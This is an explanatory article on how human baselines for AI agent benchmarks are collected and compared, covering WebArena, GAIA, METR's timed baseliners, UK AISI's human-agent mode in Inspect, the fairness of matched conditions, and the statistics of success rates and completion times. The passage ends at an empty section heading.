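# Human Baselines for AI Agents: Comparing Accuracy and Speed When People Do the Agent's Task

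## What is a human baseline for an AI agent?

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks given to an AI agent. To collect one, evaluators recruit people (the baseliners), have them attempt the tasks, and record how often they succeed and how long they take. Without that record, an agent's score is hard to interpret, because a 60% success rate could be poor, ordinary, or better than most people would manage.

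### Agents, harnesses and scores

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by using tools or a computer. A language model on its own only takes in text or images and produces text, so it needs software, called a harness, to act on anything. The harness gives the model tools, passes it the results and runs the loop of steps.

The loop is easy to see on a website. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system, with 812 tasks for agents to do on them. At each step, the harness sends the model an observation consisting of the current page's address, the open tabs and the page's content. In the paper's experiments, the content was a text outline of the page's buttons, links and fields, with every element numbered. If element 1582 is the "Add to Cart" button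 and the model replies with a command to click it, the harness clicks the button and sends back the updated page. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or runs out of steps.

A program then scores the attempt. If the task calls for a written answer, WebArena's scorer compares the reply with a stored answer. Depending on the task, it requires an exact match, looks for certain words in the reply, or has a second language model judge whether the two mean the same thing. If the task changes something on a site, the scorer inspects the site. For example, after a request to post a question in the New York forum, it opens the latest post and checks both the forum and the text. In such cases, the score depends little on what the agent reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that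 says it has booked a flight, where the result that matters is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

The success rate, or accuracy, is the share of attempts that meet the scoring criterion. Some benchmarks also report a partial score, which gives credit for the parts of a task done correctly.

Either number describes the model and the harness together, and the harness can make a large difference. In *WebArena-Pro*, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested agents in November 2026 on 300 tasks across 20 web applications. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 30.3% of them in one harness and 48.0% in another. The two set-ups also gave it different tools for audio and video, which may explain part of the gap.

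### Why 60% means little by itself

One WebArena task is to find a customer's name and email address from their phone number. The scorer checks the reply for both. Suppose an agent attempts this task ten times and passes six.

If ten office workers would all pass, the agent is unreliable at a routine lookup. If only six would pass because the other four give the name but forget the email, a mistake Zhou and colleagues saw people make, the agent is about as accurate as the workers. If none would pass because the scorer requires a format that the instructions never mention, the agent's 60% mostly reflects how often it happened to use that format.

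The best two agents in WebArena-Pro, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, each reached 62.3%. Kerboua and colleagues read this as evidence of considerable room for improvement. There is surely some, but their main results include no human success rate, so a reader cannot tell whether careful people would score 95% on these tasks or 70%. Their task selection also lowers the score. They ran an agent on each candidate task and discarded those it solved on the first try, but they did not similarly remove tasks that people find easy. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, note that this kind of selection is common and biases comparisons with people.

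### What evaluators get from a human baseline

A baseline can supply evidence that a task is solvable, a reference success rate, and a reference time.

Solvability comes first because so many tasks turn out to be broken. Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for every task, meaning a known output that passes the scorer, and warns that when a strong model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is usually at fault. A reference solution shows that some output can pass, but not that a newcomer could produce one from the instructions, since its writer may know things that the instructions leave out. In some tasks that Anthropic describes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the instructions asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests looked in one particular place. A baseliner who had only the instructions would run into the same problem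 and so reveal it to the evaluators.

Such faults remain in WebArena, where about 20% of tasks contain ambiguous instructions or annotation errors, according to *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). One task tells the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. An agent bought a product with a 100% rating and failed, because the stored answer was that the site does not support sorting by rating. With that many faulty tasks, an agent that acted sensibly throughout might score only about 80%. Some evaluators now correct the scores afterwards. For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers checked every failed run on a smaller version of the benchmark, changed a failure to a success only where the evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements, and kept both the raw and the corrected score.

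If one person completes a task with the agent's instructions, the task is solvable. A failure is much weaker evidence that it isn't, since people get careless or misread things, so the rate at which people succeed is a useful reference for an agent's score. The graduate students who attempted WebArena's tasks completed 78.24% of them. Half of their failures came from misreading the request (giving a travel distance when the task asked for a travel time), giving incomplete answers, or leaving a job partly done. An agent that completes 75% of the tasks is 25 points below a perfect score but only about three points below the students.

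The reference time indicates how big the task is, which affects how much time an agent with a given success rate can save. Let *t* be the time a person needs for the task, *c* the time a person needs to check the agent's answer, and *p* the agent's success rate. Someone who delegates the task, checks the result and redoes the failures spends *c* + (1 − *p*)*t* on average, against *t* for doing the work by hand. Delegating therefore saves time only if *c* is less than *pt*. At a 60% success rate, checking must take under 1.2 minutes for a two-minute lookup and under 24 minutes for a forty-minute task. This calculation favors the agent because it assumes that the checker catches every error and that the agent runs unattended. Evaluators also use human times to measure difficulty and to calculate the time horizon, which is the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated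 rate.

### Three things that go by the name "human performance"

Papers use the phrase for quite different measurements.

The most demanding kind of human baseline is a test under matched conditions, in which a person gets the agent's instructions, environment, tools, limits and scoring, as far as possible. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to take such tests. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and means of acting as the agents, and are asked to finish as quickly as they can. Because the person and the agent face nearly the same problem, a difference in their results has fewer possible causes.

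People at their ordinary jobs, by contrast, have their own tools and, above all, context, meaning an insider's knowledge of the project that the task instructions do not supply. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If an issue takes a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor five hours, an agent that fixes it in one hour is five times faster than the contractor and three times slower than the maintainer, so it could correctly be described as either faster or slower than a human. The contractor is the better comparison for what the agent can do with the information it received, but a company deciding whether to give the agent its maintainers' work needs to compare it with the maintainers.

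Sometimes nobody has done the task, and the human time is an expert's estimate of how long it would take. Estimates take little effort, and for very long tasks they may be the only practical option. The human times for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems from open-source projects, are such estimates. Kwa and colleagues timed people on 148 of their 169 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates for the other 21. An estimate can serve as a reference time, subject to the expert's error, but it doesn't provide a success rate. It also cannot show that the task is solvable, because nobody has tested the instructions or the scorer.

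All three can appear in a chart as a line marked "human", so readers need the accompanying details to tell them apart. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, but its requirements for human baselines aren't specific to those fields. Evaluators should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgment, along with the method behind it.

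### The first human scores

The agent benchmarks of 2023 and 2024 mostly reported a single human score beside the agents' scores. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, November 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer, such as looking up the enrolment of a particular clinical trial. People answered 92% correctly, while GPT-4, with plug-ins that the researchers picked by hand for each question, answered 15% correctly. In WebArena, published in July 2023, people scored 78.24% and the best GPT-4 agent scored 14.41%. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark for operating a whole desktop computer, followed the same pattern.

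Both of the 2023 papers did in fact record human times, though few people quote them. WebArena's students averaged 110 seconds a task. GAIA's figures, by level of difficulty, were these:

| GAIA level | Human success rate | Average human time | GPT-4 with plug-ins, success rate | GPT-4 with plug-ins, average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9% | 6.8 minutes | 30.3% | 0.65 minutes |
| 2 | 91.8% | 10.5 minutes | 9.7% | 0.53 minutes |
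| 3 | 87.3% | 17.7 minutes | 0% | not given |

So the GPT-4 of 2023 was ten to twenty times faster than people on the first two levels, and usually wrong.

GAIA's human score of 92% was a by-product of checking the questions. Two new annotators answered each of 623 draft questions. A question counted as valid if both agreed with its author, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. Mialon and colleagues computed the human score on the valid questions alone. Each of these had at least one correct answer out of two, so the score could not have been below 50%. This is a sound way to remove ambiguous questions, but it inflates the human score.

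WebArena's human baseline came from five computer science students, who attempted one task from each of 170 templates, while the agents attempted all 812 tasks. The students' guidelines were largely the same as the agents' prompt, including advice to stop if a task seemed impossible. With that advice, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and had an overall success rate of 11.70%. Its widely cited 14.41% success rate comes from a run without the advice. Because the students had the advice, the published gap between them and GPT-4 was slightly too small.

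Neither gap lasted. By October 2025, the best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran on Claude Opus 4, answered 64.8% of GAIA's 165 public questions. In May 2026, *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) reported that its agent scored 80.4% on the WebArena tasks that people had attempted, compared with 78.2% for the people. It lists 179 of those tasks, while the original paper lists 170, and a lead of that size on 179 tasks is about four tasks. Three annotators had also corrected the automatic scorer's verdicts on the agent's runs by hand, whereas the human figure was the one published in 2023. This evidence suggests that the agent had matched the five graduate students, but it is harder to say whether it had passed them.

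Some evaluations still report only a single score for human performance. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people scored 69.25% and the best agent, a 2025 version of the commercial product Manus, scored 35.29%, but its results include no human times. Other evaluators had already made timing central. Kwa and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 800 human attempts at software tasks, totaling 2,529 hours, and assigned each task a human completion time.

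## How is a person put in the agent's place, and is that fair?

To test people under matched conditions, evaluators usually keep the evaluation software and replace the model with a person. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a feature for this. UK AISI's guide *Human Agent* describes the person as one more type of agent. The person's attempt uses the same task dataset, scorer and sandbox (an isolated computer environment created for the attempt) as the model's. Only the loop that prompts the model for its next action is removed, because a person doesn't need it.

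### A session from login to submission

The guide's example comes from InterCode CTF, a set of "capture the flag" exercises in which the solver must find a string of text, the flag, hidden in a computer system. The evaluator starts the test with the usual command plus one option that substitutes a person for the model. Inspect then creates the sandbox, in this case a container (a small, self-contained Linux system), and displays a command for logging in. The baseliner can work in a terminal or an ordinary code editor connected to the container.

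Once inside, the baseliner types `task instructions` to read the instructions, which are also saved in a text file. They then work as they would on any Linux machine. They can pause the clock with `task stop`, restart it with `task start`, and leave remarks for the evaluators with `task note`. When they find the flag, they type `task submit` followed by the flag, and the scorer handles it like a model's answer. For tasks that require changing files, the evaluator can set the software to accept a submission without an answer, and the scorer inspects the container. A baseliner who can't finish in the time allowed types `task quit`, which submits an empty answer. Inspect records the terminal by default, so evaluators can replay the session later.

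Preparing a task for a person can expose a fault in it. The dataset has to contain the complete instructions, but UK AISI warns that many existing tasks don't meet this requirement because their developers put some of the instructions in the code that prompts the model. InterCode CTF needed changes before people could take it. Without those changes, the baseliners would have received less information than the models, and any resulting failures would have looked like human error.

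Even with the same sandbox and scorer, some settings can favor the person. The evaluator may turn on a `task score` command, which lets the baseliner check a possible answer before submitting it. The evaluator may also have the software compare the answer with a required pattern, which can catch formatting mistakes. For tasks that need the web, the baseliner can use a normal browser outside the container. If the agent has none of this help, the help accounts for part of the difference in scores.

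Kwa and colleagues report that METR's baseliners worked in Vivaria, the same open-source platform METR used to run its agents. METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. A recording of the terminal alone would not show a chatbot open in another window.

Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. A ten-minute task might involve five minutes of actual work. People also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to set up port forwarding (a way of redirecting network traffic).

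METR's usual setup adds from a few seconds to tens of seconds, which would obscure how long very short tasks take. Some, such as picking out which file is a shell script, take about three seconds in total. METR therefore built a separate web app for these tasks. It starts the timer after the person has read the general instructions and stops it when they choose a response. This better measures how long the decision takes, but the person is no longer in the agent's environment.

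### How close can the match be?

The loosest comparisons share only the task, as when METR set its agents beside the maintainers of its own code.

Inspect and Vivaria add a shared sandbox, tools and scorer. This works especially well for command-line tasks, because programmers designed the terminal for people and many use it every day. Both people and agents can complete the tasks in HCAST, METR's main collection of longer tasks, by editing text through a command shell, so a software engineer is at little disadvantage.

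Websites and desktop programs are harder to match. WebArena's agents work from a numbered text outline, whereas a person ordinarily sees the page and moves a mouse. Evaluators can give the agent a screen, mouse and keyboard too, but it will still use them differently from a person. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) reports similar increases in actions for agents and people using screen readers, the programs that read a screen aloud to blind users. An agent with a screen reader performed 3.0 times as many actions as an agent without one, and blind and low-vision people performed 2.9 times as many as sighted people. But the people more often switched between typing, navigating and managing the screen reader's speech, while agents relied more on long stretches of typing and on selecting items directly. So even when agents and people have the same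 equipment and their actions increase by a similar factor, an evaluator can't assume that the extra actions are of the same kind.

Another option is to restrict people and agents to the same short list of moves. The ARC Prize Foundation did this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and makes one move. The player can press one of five keys, undo a move or select a cell, though some games allow only some of these. The game does not change until the player acts.

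The Foundation compares people with agents by the number of moves they need, and counts neither time nor the agent's internal reasoning. Reading slowly therefore doesn't hurt a player's score, but trying everything at random does. The drawback is that the result doesn't show whether the person or the agent would finish first, since an agent could deliberate for an hour between moves without lowering its score.

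### People who saw only the model's text

*Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason* (Bishop, Li and colleagues, 2024), from Google Research, went further and gave people only the prompts that the model received. The researchers were building agents that used a language model, PaLM 2, to operate Android phones. The model received only text descriptions of each screen, which the researchers produced from the data that Android supplies to accessibility software. These descriptions omitted a lot and included a lot of clutter. In one example, a heart icon appeared simply as an "image", and a third of the text described elements that weren't visible on the screen. The component that carried out the agent's actions also sometimes clicked on the wrong thing.

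At every step, Bishop and colleagues asked the model to infer five things: what the last action had really been, what the screen showed, how far the task had progressed, whether there had been any mistakes, and whether the task was finished. These are the "latent state" in the paper's title, meaning facts that the agent can't observe directly.

For the human comparison, the researchers recruited five volunteers who were experts in Android programming. The volunteers answered the same questions as the model for 27 steps from five randomly chosen tasks, using the same prompts and no screenshots. As their one concession, the researchers color-coded the screen descriptions to make the long blocks of text easier to navigate. They fed the volunteers' answers into the prompts for later questions, as they did with the model's. Because the model had no memory beyond its prompt, they never gave a volunteer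 two screens fewer than four steps apart.

| What had to be inferred | PaLM 2, accuracy over 27 steps | People, accuracy over 27 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Previous action | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Content of the screen | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| Progress so far | 96.3% | 70.4% |
| Previous mistakes | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| Whether the task was finished | 96.3% | 77.8% |

The largest gap, on progress, amounts to 26 steps against 19 and was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The gap on completion was borderline (p = 0.06), and the other three results showed no significant difference. This is weak evidence, because even if people and the model were equally good at everything, five independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value of 0.02 or lower about one time in ten.

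The memory rule also affects how to read the result on progress. Someone who follows a task from the beginning remembers what has happened, but these volunteers had to rely on a written summary. None of them had worked on the three preceding screens, so someone else had always written the latest entries. In effect, the human score reflects five people working in relay. The model also relied on notes from earlier steps, but it had written all of them itself.

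Bishop and colleagues took the result as evidence that the model performed strongly on this task, which is reasonable if "this task" means interpreting the model's own text input. The experiment doesn't show that PaLM 2 understood phones better than Android experts did, because the experts weren't shown a phone. Good inferences also didn't guarantee that an agent could complete whole tasks, since one that used them completed only 45.9% of 135. PaLM 2 is now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but few experiments have matched the conditions for people and model so strictly.

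### What evaluators cannot equalize

Reading speed is the most obvious difference. A model can take in a long screen description in seconds, and color-coding the text only partly makes up for a person's slower reading. The agent's speed also depends on equipment. METR says its agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, but it doesn't publish exact times because they vary so much with the setup and the company running the model.

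A model can consult any text still in its prompt, while a person can't reproduce a long document word for word after one reading. But evaluators can clear a model's memory of the test between attempts, which they can't do with a person. METR runs each agent six times per task, starting afresh each time. A baseliner who repeats a task already knows where the difficulty lies, so every fresh human attempt needs a new person.

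People also get tired and bored. Kwa and colleagues suspected that some of their baseliners gave up because of boredom or an interruption. Inspect's pause command stops the clock during breaks, but a person may keep thinking about the task, and if they solve it during a break, their recorded time will be too short. Forbidding breaks in an eight-hour task would mean measuring stamina as well as skill.

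Practice is easier to provide, though evaluators may overlook it. Before METR tests an agent, it tries the model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes failures caused by the setup. A baseliner who first logs in when the timer starts has had no such preparation. A practice task would probably remove much of the time that METR's baseliners spent learning how to submit. If it resembles the real tasks too closely, though, people will learn the solutions as well as the software.

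Practice can't equalize prior knowledge. METR attributes much of its agents' speed to taking fewer actions, since they often write code in one go and look up less. The baseliner reading about port forwarding is learning something the agent may not need to look up. People also have years of ordinary experience with shops, files and forms, and how much of it is relevant depends on whom the evaluators hire.

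A model may also have trained on something very close to the test. The earlier ARC puzzles used grids of numbers, each standing for a color. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 on them, its prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which number meant which color. The model still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. The Foundation concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material. It also described how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning.

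For its new games, the Foundation avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game different from the others and from existing video games. This reduces the advantage that people or agents get from earlier practice. An evaluator testing office software tasks can't do the same, because familiarity with the software is part of the job.

### Is a matched test fair?

The case for matching is that it separates ability from equipment. Equipment can greatly change an agent's score. In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 some of the constraints under which blind and low-vision people use computers. The agent attempted 60 everyday tasks on a Windows computer. It completed 78.3% of them with its normal screen, mouse and keyboard, 41.7% with only the keyboard, and 28.3% with the view magnified to 150%,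 which showed less of the screen at once.

The model and the tasks were the same throughout, so the interface caused the agent's drop of between 37 and 50 percentage points. If the researchers had compared the magnified agent with people using a full screen, they might have attributed the effect of its limited view to a lack of intelligence. Likewise, when people do badly through an unfamiliar interface, the interface may be the cause.

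Matching also corrects a habit of comparing machines with an idealized person. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. WebArena's students, for example, failed more than a fifth of their tasks, although one might expect any competent adult to get a simple web task right. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) likewise argues that rigorously testing people on the same task helps researchers make accurate claims about an algorithm's success rate.

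The case against matching conditions is that the shared conditions usually suit the model. A programmer who took the model's place in WebArena's harness would have to read an outline of each page, find the number of the right button and type a command to click it. Given enough time, most programmers could probably finish most of the tasks, but their times would largely reflect the tedium of shopping from a numbered list, which nobody does when a browser is available.

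The results are therefore easier to interpret when people succeed through the model's interface and the model fails. The text evidently contained enough information and the commands were sufficient, so the interface doesn't explain the failure. If the model succeeds and people fail, the difference might reflect ability or just how hard the outline is for people to read. The PaLM 2 experiment had this less informative outcome.

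*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses a distinction from linguistics and psychology to deal with this problem. Competence is what a creature or system knows or can do, and performance is what it does in a particular test. Performance doesn't always reflect competence. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats in the air. They apparently know that things fall, and drop their toys for other reasons, possibly poor motor control.

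Removing the obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that a difference is real. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but that might be only because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This made it more plausible that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or give each a version of the task that suits it. His examples come mainly from image recognition. In an experiment he ran with a colleague, people looked at patterns of visual noise that a neural network had labeled with names such as "crossword puzzle". Hardly anyone would describe the patterns that way unprompted, but the network could only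 choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they picked the network's label more often than chance would predict, so part of what had looked like a strange failure of machine vision came from the answer format.

Giving each side its own version can be just as revealing. In one line of research, people and networks were first tested on image patches selected for people. When the patches shrank below a certain size, people's ability to recognize the object collapsed, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually, which seemed to show a fundamental difference in how the two see. When other researchers selected patches for the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as abruptly.

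On this reasoning, the fairest test of an agent and an office worker might give the agent its text outline and the worker a normal browser. The evaluator would then have to show that the two versions are equally difficult, which isn't necessary with a matched test.

Firestone was mainly interested in whether machines and people have similar underlying capacities, and for that purpose a bad interface is a nuisance to remove. But a company that wants its invoices processed will get the agent with whatever interface it has, and an agent that can't find a button is no use even if it understands invoices perfectly. People may also disagree about what counts as equipment. Finding the relevant line in a long, cluttered screen description might be just an obstacle for a person, but for an agent that reads such descriptions all day, it is arguably a large part of the skill being tested.

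Researchers sometimes put the model in the person's place instead. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), most of the models played a text version of a learning game that people had played on a website. As a check, the researchers had GPT-5.4 use the website, with the same instructions and training as the human participants. It tended to repeat its choices whether or not they had worked, while GPT-5, playing the text version, favored choices that had worked. The difference might come from the interface or from the models themselves. Running one model in both versions, as Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues did with their three setups, would have settled which.

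Which design is best depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Design | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Shared task, with people using their own tools and knowledge | Would the agent do this job better or faster than the people who do it now? |
| Shared sandbox, tools and scorer | How would a skilled newcomer do with what the agent had? |
| Shared list of moves, counted in moves | Which of them works out an unfamiliar problem more efficiently? |
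| People restricted to the model's text | Does the text contain enough information, and does the model use it as well as a person can? |
| Agent restricted to a person's interface | Can the agent work with the equipment people have? |

### What to report about the people and the test

No comparison matches people and agents in every respect, so readers need to know what differed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for basic facts about the people and their test, as well as details that help readers judge how far to trust a human baseline.

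If a report describes the baseliners as experts, it should give their field of expertise and their education or relevant experience. It should also disclose anything about recruitment that might bias the sample, such as taking all the experts from one research group.

Anyone reporting human scores should include a measure of uncertainty and say if people answered only a random subset of the questions or only those in their own field. The standard allows for some necessary differences from the AI's test, because developers design these tests primarily for models and people may need a friendlier format, such as a survey form.

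The report should also state how much time people had. Ideally, it also covers how the evaluators motivated them, how long a typical question took, and anything that went wrong. People, like models, can score below their ability in a badly run test, and an artificially low human score makes the model look more capable, and so more dangerous. This information belongs in the developer's report even if another organization collected the baseline.

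The standard mainly concerns question-and-answer tests and doesn't list a few details that matter for agent tasks. Readers should know whether people saw the ordinary screen or the text the model receives, whether they had a practice session, and whether they could check their score before submitting. Readers also need to know whether the clock stopped for breaks and whether it ran while people read the instructions, since METR's recordings suggest that reading can take up a large part of a short task.

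Developers have not always met even the basic requirements. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, all of which predated it. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

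That comparison also had a mismatch, which they disclosed. On the virology test, the experts had to identify every correct answer to a question, whereas Gemini had to pick only one. The format can have a large effect on scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when picking one answer and 44% when finding them all, although the two versions also used slightly different questions.

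## How are human accuracy and completion time calculated?

After testing, an evaluator has a score and a time for each attempt. The evaluator must make several choices to turn these into one success rate and one completion time, and some of those choices can lengthen the reported human time by half. The evaluator makes the first choice before testing begins, when deciding what to ask of the baseliners.

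### Reaching a target or filling a fixed time

Kwa and colleagues used two designs. On tasks from HCAST, baseliners had to reach a target score as quickly as they could, and METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. Each attempt therefore produced a success or a failure and, for the successes, a completion time. HCAST's scoring programs give each attempt a score from 0 to 1, and many give only 0 or 1. For tasks where scores in between are possible, METR set the target by hand and used the same target for agents.

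RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems, fixes the time instead. In one problem, the person receives a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data) and must make it run as fast as possible without changing its behavior. Such a task has no natural end, since the script could always be a little faster. METR gave people eight hours to get the best score they could, so the human time for every RE-Bench task is eight hours by definition. Kwa and colleagues then used the mean score of the people who had spent between seven and nine hours as the pass mark for agents.

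An agent passes an HCAST task by completing it, regardless of how many people could, but passes a RE-Bench task by at least matching the average score people achieved in about eight hours. If the human scores are spread evenly around their mean, roughly half of those people would also fail, so an agent that passes half the time performs about as well as they did. The people also had access to AI tools, which may have raised their scores and therefore the pass mark.

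With a fixed time, everyone who stays to the end produces a usable score. But evaluators can't tell from a final score how long a person needs to reach a given level unless they also track progress during the session. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot from November 2026 that did this. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, with help from one of two Anthropic models that METR assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI help, but the same way of converting scores to times would work for comparing an agent with unaided people.

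### The success rate and its uncertainty

If people succeed in 14 of 20 attempts, their success rate is 70%. Another 20 attempts would probably give a somewhat different rate, so the 70% should come with an uncertainty interval.

A good choice for small samples is the Wilson interval, named after the mathematician Edwin B. Wilson. With success rate *p*, number of attempts *n*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two parts are:

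- center = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- margin = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 14 successes in 20 attempts, the Wilson interval has a center of 66.8% and a margin of 18.7 points, so it runs from about 48% to 85%. An agent that scores 60% on the same tasks may therefore be worse than people, equal to them, or better. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a similar range of 50% to 90%. But if all 20 attempts succeed, it gives 100% with no margin, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

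Both formulas treat attempts as independent, which human attempts seldom are. WebArena's students completed 78.24% of 170 tasks, which gives a Wilson interval of 71% to 84%. But only five students did the work, so if one was unusually careless, that affected dozens of tasks. The true uncertainty about how well such students do is therefore larger than that interval indicates.

Kwa and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their agents' results by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the existing data. They drew task families (groups of similar tasks) at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task, and recalculated the result. They did this 10,000 times and used the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty. An evaluator could resample people in the same way, but five people provide little data to draw from.

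Measured human accuracy also depends on whether the evaluator averages over attempts or over tasks. Suppose eight people try an easy task and all succeed, while two try a hard one and both fail. Pooling the attempts gives a success rate of 80%, and averaging the two tasks gives 50%. The two methods give the same result for agents that make the same number of attempts at every task, as they usually do, but can differ a lot for people because baseliners often choose their tasks or drop them.

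An agent can start afresh each time, so repeated runs show whether it succeeds at a task reliably or only sometimes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Because people can't start afresh on a task they have already tried, a human success rate for one task has to come from several people making one attempt each.

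Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimate in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks in METR's data typically have about four human attempts each. Two successes in four attempts give an interval of 15% to 85% for the success rate. The same result could also mean either that every engineer has an even chance at the task or that half of them know the trick and the other half don't. Human success rates are therefore mostly useful for whole sets of tasks.

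METR's human success rates vary greatly between task sets. On the short tasks, which take a few seconds each, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%. On HCAST, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successes from about 460 attempts, or 62%. The 62% is rough because METR also discarded attempts that broke the rules. In the paper's main text, the same 286 successes are out of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench combined. Adding the short-task attempts brings the total to just over 800. Nearly all of the 2,529 hours went into the 558 longer attempts, or about four and a half hours each.

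On the longer tasks, people often succeeded less than half the time. METR gives these success rates little weight because of how it paid people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even imperfect human success rates are a better reference than a fixed 50% for tasks of every length, because 50% is stricter than human level on long tasks where people fall short of it.

### Dropping the tasks that people failed

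Evaluators often remove tasks after seeing how people do on them. METR wrote 71 very short tasks, then excluded those that more than one baseliner failed, leaving 66. When people who know the field fail a question that should take a few seconds, the question may well be flawed.

As with GAIA's questions, the filter also raises the human score. For example, if ten tasks get four attempts each, and everyone succeeds on eight of them but only one person in four succeeds on each of the other two, the human success rate is 34 out of 40, or 85%. Removing those two tasks raises it to 100%. That figure is fairer if the two tasks were broken, but if they were only hard, the evaluator has removed evidence that people find some tasks hard, and perhaps also the tasks on which an agent would have beaten them.

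An evaluator can avoid this by using one group of people to find the faulty tasks and another to measure the success rate. Kwa and colleagues did something similar when they confirmed that each task could be completed by at least one person. Many of those people were METR's own staff or worked under different conditions, so their attempts don't count in the human baseline. An evaluator who can't afford two groups can still publish the human success rate from before and after the filter.

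Accuracy and completion time also depend on whether people could retry. On METR's short multiple-choice tasks, people could choose only once, which prevented guessing. On the fill-in-the-blank tasks, they could keep trying until they got the answer or skipped the question, so a success means the person eventually got it right, and the time includes any wrong attempts.

### Why METR uses the geometric mean

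Completion times for one task vary a great deal between people, and mostly upwards, because a one-hour task can easily take someone five hours but can't take less than zero. Kwa and colleagues found that the times in their data were roughly log-normal, which means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. People therefore take twice the usual time about as often as they take half of it.

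For data like these, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of their product, where *n* is the number of times. For people who finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the product is 216,000 and its cube root is 60 minutes. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 63.3 minutes. A very slow person raises the arithmetic mean more than the geometric mean. If the slowest person had needed 900 minutes instead of 90, the arithmetic mean would be 333 minutes and the geometric mean 129.

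Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicted agents' success better. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors wrote that the arithmetic mean would have made the human times about 25% longer. The geometric mean describes a typical person's time, but a manager staffing a hundred such tasks needs the arithmetic mean, because the company pays for the total hours, including the very slow attempts.

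Even a good average of three completion times is imprecise. In March, METR (2026) measured how much times varied on tasks that more than one person had completed. About 80% of individual times fell within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, which METR estimated from the geometric mean. Averaging divides the error, on a logarithmic scale, by the square root of the number of people. By that rule, the geometric mean of three times should fall within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time. The true length of the 60-minute task above could easily be 35 or 105 minutes.

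### People who did not finish

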